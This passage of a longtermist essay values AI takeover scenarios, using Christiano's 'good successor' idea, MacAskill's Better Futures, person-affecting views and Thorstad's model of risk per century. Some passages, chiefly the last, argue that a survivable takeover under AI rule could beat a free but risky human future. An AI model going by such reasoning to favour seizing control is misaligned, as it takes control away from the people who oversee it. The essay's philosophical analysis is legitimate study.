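These results depend on the forecaster's belief that the loss of control is permanent. If she gave the survivors in B and C a 10% chance of eventually regaining everything, the share lost in each would fall to about 89%, and her total to about 24%. Survival matters here, as in Parfit's 99% war, because survivors can rebuild.

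### What would an AI-run future be worth?

Raising the assumed worth of an AI-run future from nothing to half lowers her expected loss by about 10 percentage points, far more than changing any assumption about deaths does. Researchers disagree widely about how much such a future is worth, and few have tried to estimate it.

Christiano guessed that if unaligned AI systems spread through the universe and achieved their own goals, this would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building them. He added that more thought could lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

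Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI's welfare matters with whether the things it wants are good. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. People who are happy to hand the future to AI systems often compare them to children, who will make their own strange art. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare them to companies, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some descendant of profit. He also worried that developers would soon be able to build systems that seem to deserve sympathy, whether or not they do.

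But he didn't think every such AI would be a disaster. He would hesitate to wrong an alien civilisation for the benefit of people on Earth, and an AI that resembled one might deserve the same consideration. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, that gamble is worth 90% as much as a future with aligned AI, so a future under a good successor has to be worth at least that much. He suspected that some unaligned AIs would be good successors.

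The next table shows how the invented forecaster's loss changes with the answer. It uses the same value for A, B and C and ignores the small share that surviving humans might keep.

| Worth of an AI-run future, compared with one that people control | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| −50% (half as bad as a good future is good) | 35.6% |
| 0% | 25.6% |
| 25%, Christiano's guess | 20.6% |
| 50% | 15.6% |
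| 90%, Christiano's minimum for a good successor | 7.6% |
| 100% | 5.6% |

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that responds to Christiano, suggests that many people choose a value near 0% because they picture a stereotypical AI that turns everything into paperclips or has alien or random preferences. The essay's evidence for the influence of this stereotype includes a Twitter poll. A poll can't show that the stereotype is wrong, but the essay's point is fair. Developers train AI systems on human writing and to do human work, so the systems' goals might end up much closer to people's than randomly chosen goals would be.

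Parfit's two groups would also need different facts to settle the question. A utilitarian would need to know whether the AI systems, or the beings they create, feel anything. Someone who values science and art might see some value in a civilisation of unconscious machines that kept proving theorems, unless they think an achievement nobody experiences is worthless.

A high value has uncomfortable consequences. At 50%, the formula treats a takeover that kills everyone (A) as a smaller loss than a permanent human dictatorship (E). Above 100%, it treats A as an improvement. The formula gives no special weight to the wrong of killing 8 billion people, so anyone who thinks that nothing that happens in other galaxies can outweigh this wrong needs a different formula.

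#### Futures that fall short without a disaster

The table sets the loss in F at zero, although people who stay in control could still waste most of their opportunities. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues argued that a future can avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of the best one people could achieve, so making surviving futures better may matter as much as making survival more likely. They were challenging the view that anyone who cares most about the distant future should work only on existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* opens with that view, which Bostrom suggested when he argued that, for a certain kind of utilitarian, reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

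If F is worth only 20% of the best possible future, the invented forecaster's expected future is worth about 15% of the best. Preventing all five bad outcomes would raise this to 20%, while doubling the worth of F and preventing none of them would raise it to about 29%. Someone who accepts these figures might care more about what people do with their freedom than about p(doom) in any sense.

#### Futures worse than extinction

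Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. Greenblatt's list of motives for harming people includes threats and strange preferences about humans. He thinks threats would probably lead to results worse than death. He also thinks strange preferences could make the universe as a whole somewhat worse than an empty one, though much less bad than one in which an AI maximised suffering.

An AI might also cause suffering without intending to. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence that needed huge numbers of worker minds might find pain an efficient way to guide them too. If it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for another method. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, or how simple a mind can be and still suffer.

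In these futures, the share of value lost is more than 100%. If the forecaster moved one percentage point from C to a future as bad as a good future is good, her total would rise by only about one point. If the future were ten times as bad, the same change would add about 10 points, twice her loss from A. Her result would then depend mostly on one small probability and on how she weighs suffering against happiness.

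### Do disagreements about deaths change priorities?

Greenblatt estimates how many people a takeover would kill, but he writes in notes that Redwood Research published that, on typical worldviews, people shouldn't act very differently if they expect it to kill 25% of people or 90%, or if they think it has a 10% chance of causing extinction or a 90% chance. Humans would lose power either way, and the future would probably be much less good.

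When future generations count, the share of AI takeovers that cause extinction barely changes the expected loss if survivors would keep very little of the future's value. This holds even for estimates as far apart as 10% and 90%, which most people would call a large disagreement. With the forecaster's 20% chance of takeover, and with survivors keeping 1% of the future's value, her expected loss from takeover is 19.8% of that value if a tenth of takeovers cause extinction and 20.0% if nine tenths do, a difference too small for any sensible plan to depend on.

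For people alive today, the difference is much larger. With the same 20% chance of takeover, expected deaths are 5% of humanity (about 410 million people) if a takeover kills a quarter of people, and 18% (about 1.5 billion) if it kills 90%. The share killed can also change the decision whether to adopt AI. In one example from Jones's model, which discounts later welfare, the acceptable extinction risk is 4.9%. If survivors share in the benefits of AI, the acceptable probability of takeover is about 20% when a takeover kills a quarter of people and 5.4% when it kills 90%. A government that expected a 10% chance of takeover would therefore adopt AI if a takeover would kill a quarter of people, but not if it would kill 90%.

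Greenblatt's claim still holds for many decisions that concern only people alive now. Someone deciding whether to fund more safety research would probably make the same choice at 410 million expected deaths as at 1.5 billion. The claim is weakest where the costs and benefits are close, or where people have to choose between different kinds of work.

Two funders who agree on every forecast could still choose different projects if one wants to reduce expected fatalities and the other the longtermist loss. Suppose that one project could ensure that an AI that takes over is slightly kinder, turning A into C, and another could prevent C altogether. In the forecaster's numbers, the first would reduce expected fatalities by 4.9 percentage points and the second by 0.2. But if an AI-run future is worthless, the first would reduce the longtermist loss by 0.05 points and the second by 9.9.

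### Should people who may never exist count?

How much extinction matters depends heavily on whether it is important that people exist in the future, a question Beckstead considers in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*. He also asks whether each additional period of human flourishing is worth less than the one before. If so, a billion more years might not be worth much more than a million, and the gap in badness between Parfit's two wars would shrink.

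In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a dialogue on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, one speaker imagines everyone who exists or ever could exist standing in one place. More than 99.999% of them are only potential people. Someone alive today might prevent 10,000 early deaths with great effort, or reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million, which would help about 100 million of these people. If potential people count fully, the second choice is 10,000 times better.

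The obvious objection is that people who are never born lose nothing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so the main difference between Parfit's two wars is the last 82 million deaths.

Parfit replied that large policies change who is born, because they affect when and with whom people have children. Suppose that a cheap policy will kill many people in a few centuries, and that those people would never have existed under a more expensive policy. If their lives were worth living, the cheap policy was worse for nobody, so a narrow person-affecting view implies that their deaths don't count against it. In a lecture, Parfit called this implication clearly false and concluded that the deaths are just as bad as they would be if they were worse for the victims. Similarly, most people born after an AI takeover would not otherwise have existed, so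 a narrow person-affecting view could not count their lack of freedom as a harm to them.

This is a strong argument for caring about how well future people live, but it doesn't show that more people would be better. Someone could accept it and still deny that extinction harms the unborn. Parfit also admitted he had not found a satisfactory theory. If a future's value is the sum of the happiness in it, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A future in which an AI filled the galaxies with barely contented digital minds might then be better than one with humanity at its best.

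The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in the longtermism newsletter Future Matters, offer a different reply. They argue that even people who find a person-affecting view more plausible could be wrong, so they should give possible lives some value. There could be so many of these lives that even a small value for each would add up to a large total. The figures in the Cold Takes dialogue imply about 10 million billion potential people, who at 1% of normal weight would still count for about 12,000 times as much as everyone alive today.

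However, a person who gives weight to ethical theories they think are probably wrong has to do so consistently. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) examines the view of antinatalists, who hold that it would be wrong to choose survival over extinction, even if the extra people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. A small weight on that theory, multiplied by the same enormous population, counts in favour of extinction. People who find antinatalism absurd can give it less weight, but then the answer depends on how they divide their confidence between theories, and the size of the future only magnifies the result.

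AI risk would still matter if future people didn't count. According to Future Matters, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that work on AI risk saves roughly as many present-life equivalents per dollar as work on animal welfare. He concluded that existential risk isn't clearly a better cause than global health unless future people count. His estimate is a reason to keep some funding for AI risk, though the case is much weaker than the longtermist one.

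### Can anyone predict so far ahead?

Estimating the expected loss also requires a judgement about events millions of years away, although experts struggle to forecast the next ten years. The usual reply is that forecasters don't need to predict the details. Because extinction is permanent, they only need to know that humanity would otherwise have had a future and that it would probably have been good.

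This reply is much weaker for takeover. The forecaster has to predict whether AI rule will last, what the AI systems will want after a million years of changing themselves, and whether the result will be worth anything. Christiano's range of 0% to more than 90% shows how little anyone knows about the last of these. If the forecaster thought 0% and 90% equally likely, she could average them to 45% and get a loss of 16.6%, but that figure would only reflect how little she knows.

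Given the same uncertainty, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because people who keep control can think for longer before they make an irreversible choice. This argument for avoiding takeover doesn't require an exact value for an AI-run future, but it depends on people using the time well and on nobody making the choice for them in the meantime.

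### Does high risk make the future worth less?

Many longtermists believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts their way of counting future generations, but he argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second, because a civilisation that faces a high risk in every century probably won't last long enough to have an enormous future.

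In his simplest model, each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. This adds f × r to the chance of surviving the century, and surviving is worth v ÷ r (this century and all the expected centuries after it), so the cut is worth f × v. The risk r cancels out, which means that halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) gains only v, the value of one century.

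The result changes if later centuries are more valuable, but reducing risk is still worth less when the risk per century is high. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times when the risk is 0.2%.

Longtermists can reply that the risk is high now but will fall once humanity learns to manage dangerous technology. Future Matters attributes this view, called the time of perils hypothesis, to Ord and most other prominent writers on existential risk. The hypothesis can support the longtermist conclusion if the dangerous period is short. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one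 century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the period ended.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would make the risk thousands of times smaller. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, when the main worry is new technology, and that its result holds only if societies divide their resources optimally.

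If he is right, the invented forecaster's 25% loss is a quarter of something much smaller. For a future worth four centuries, that is one century. The 5% loss in D would also be far too low, because a disaster that took a century to recover from would use up much of the time humanity could expect to have. Deaths among people alive now would make up a much larger share of the total loss, and Greenblatt's claim would be harder to defend.

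Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. That authority might be a misaligned AI. Suppose that free people face a 20% risk of extinction every century, while people under AI rule face a 0.1% risk but live lives worth half as much. In Thorstad's simplest model, the free future is then worth four centuries of free life, and the future under AI rule is worth about 500. Someone who expects humanity to stay in great danger therefore has less reason to treat a survivable takeover as equal to extinction, as long as the AI keeps people alive.
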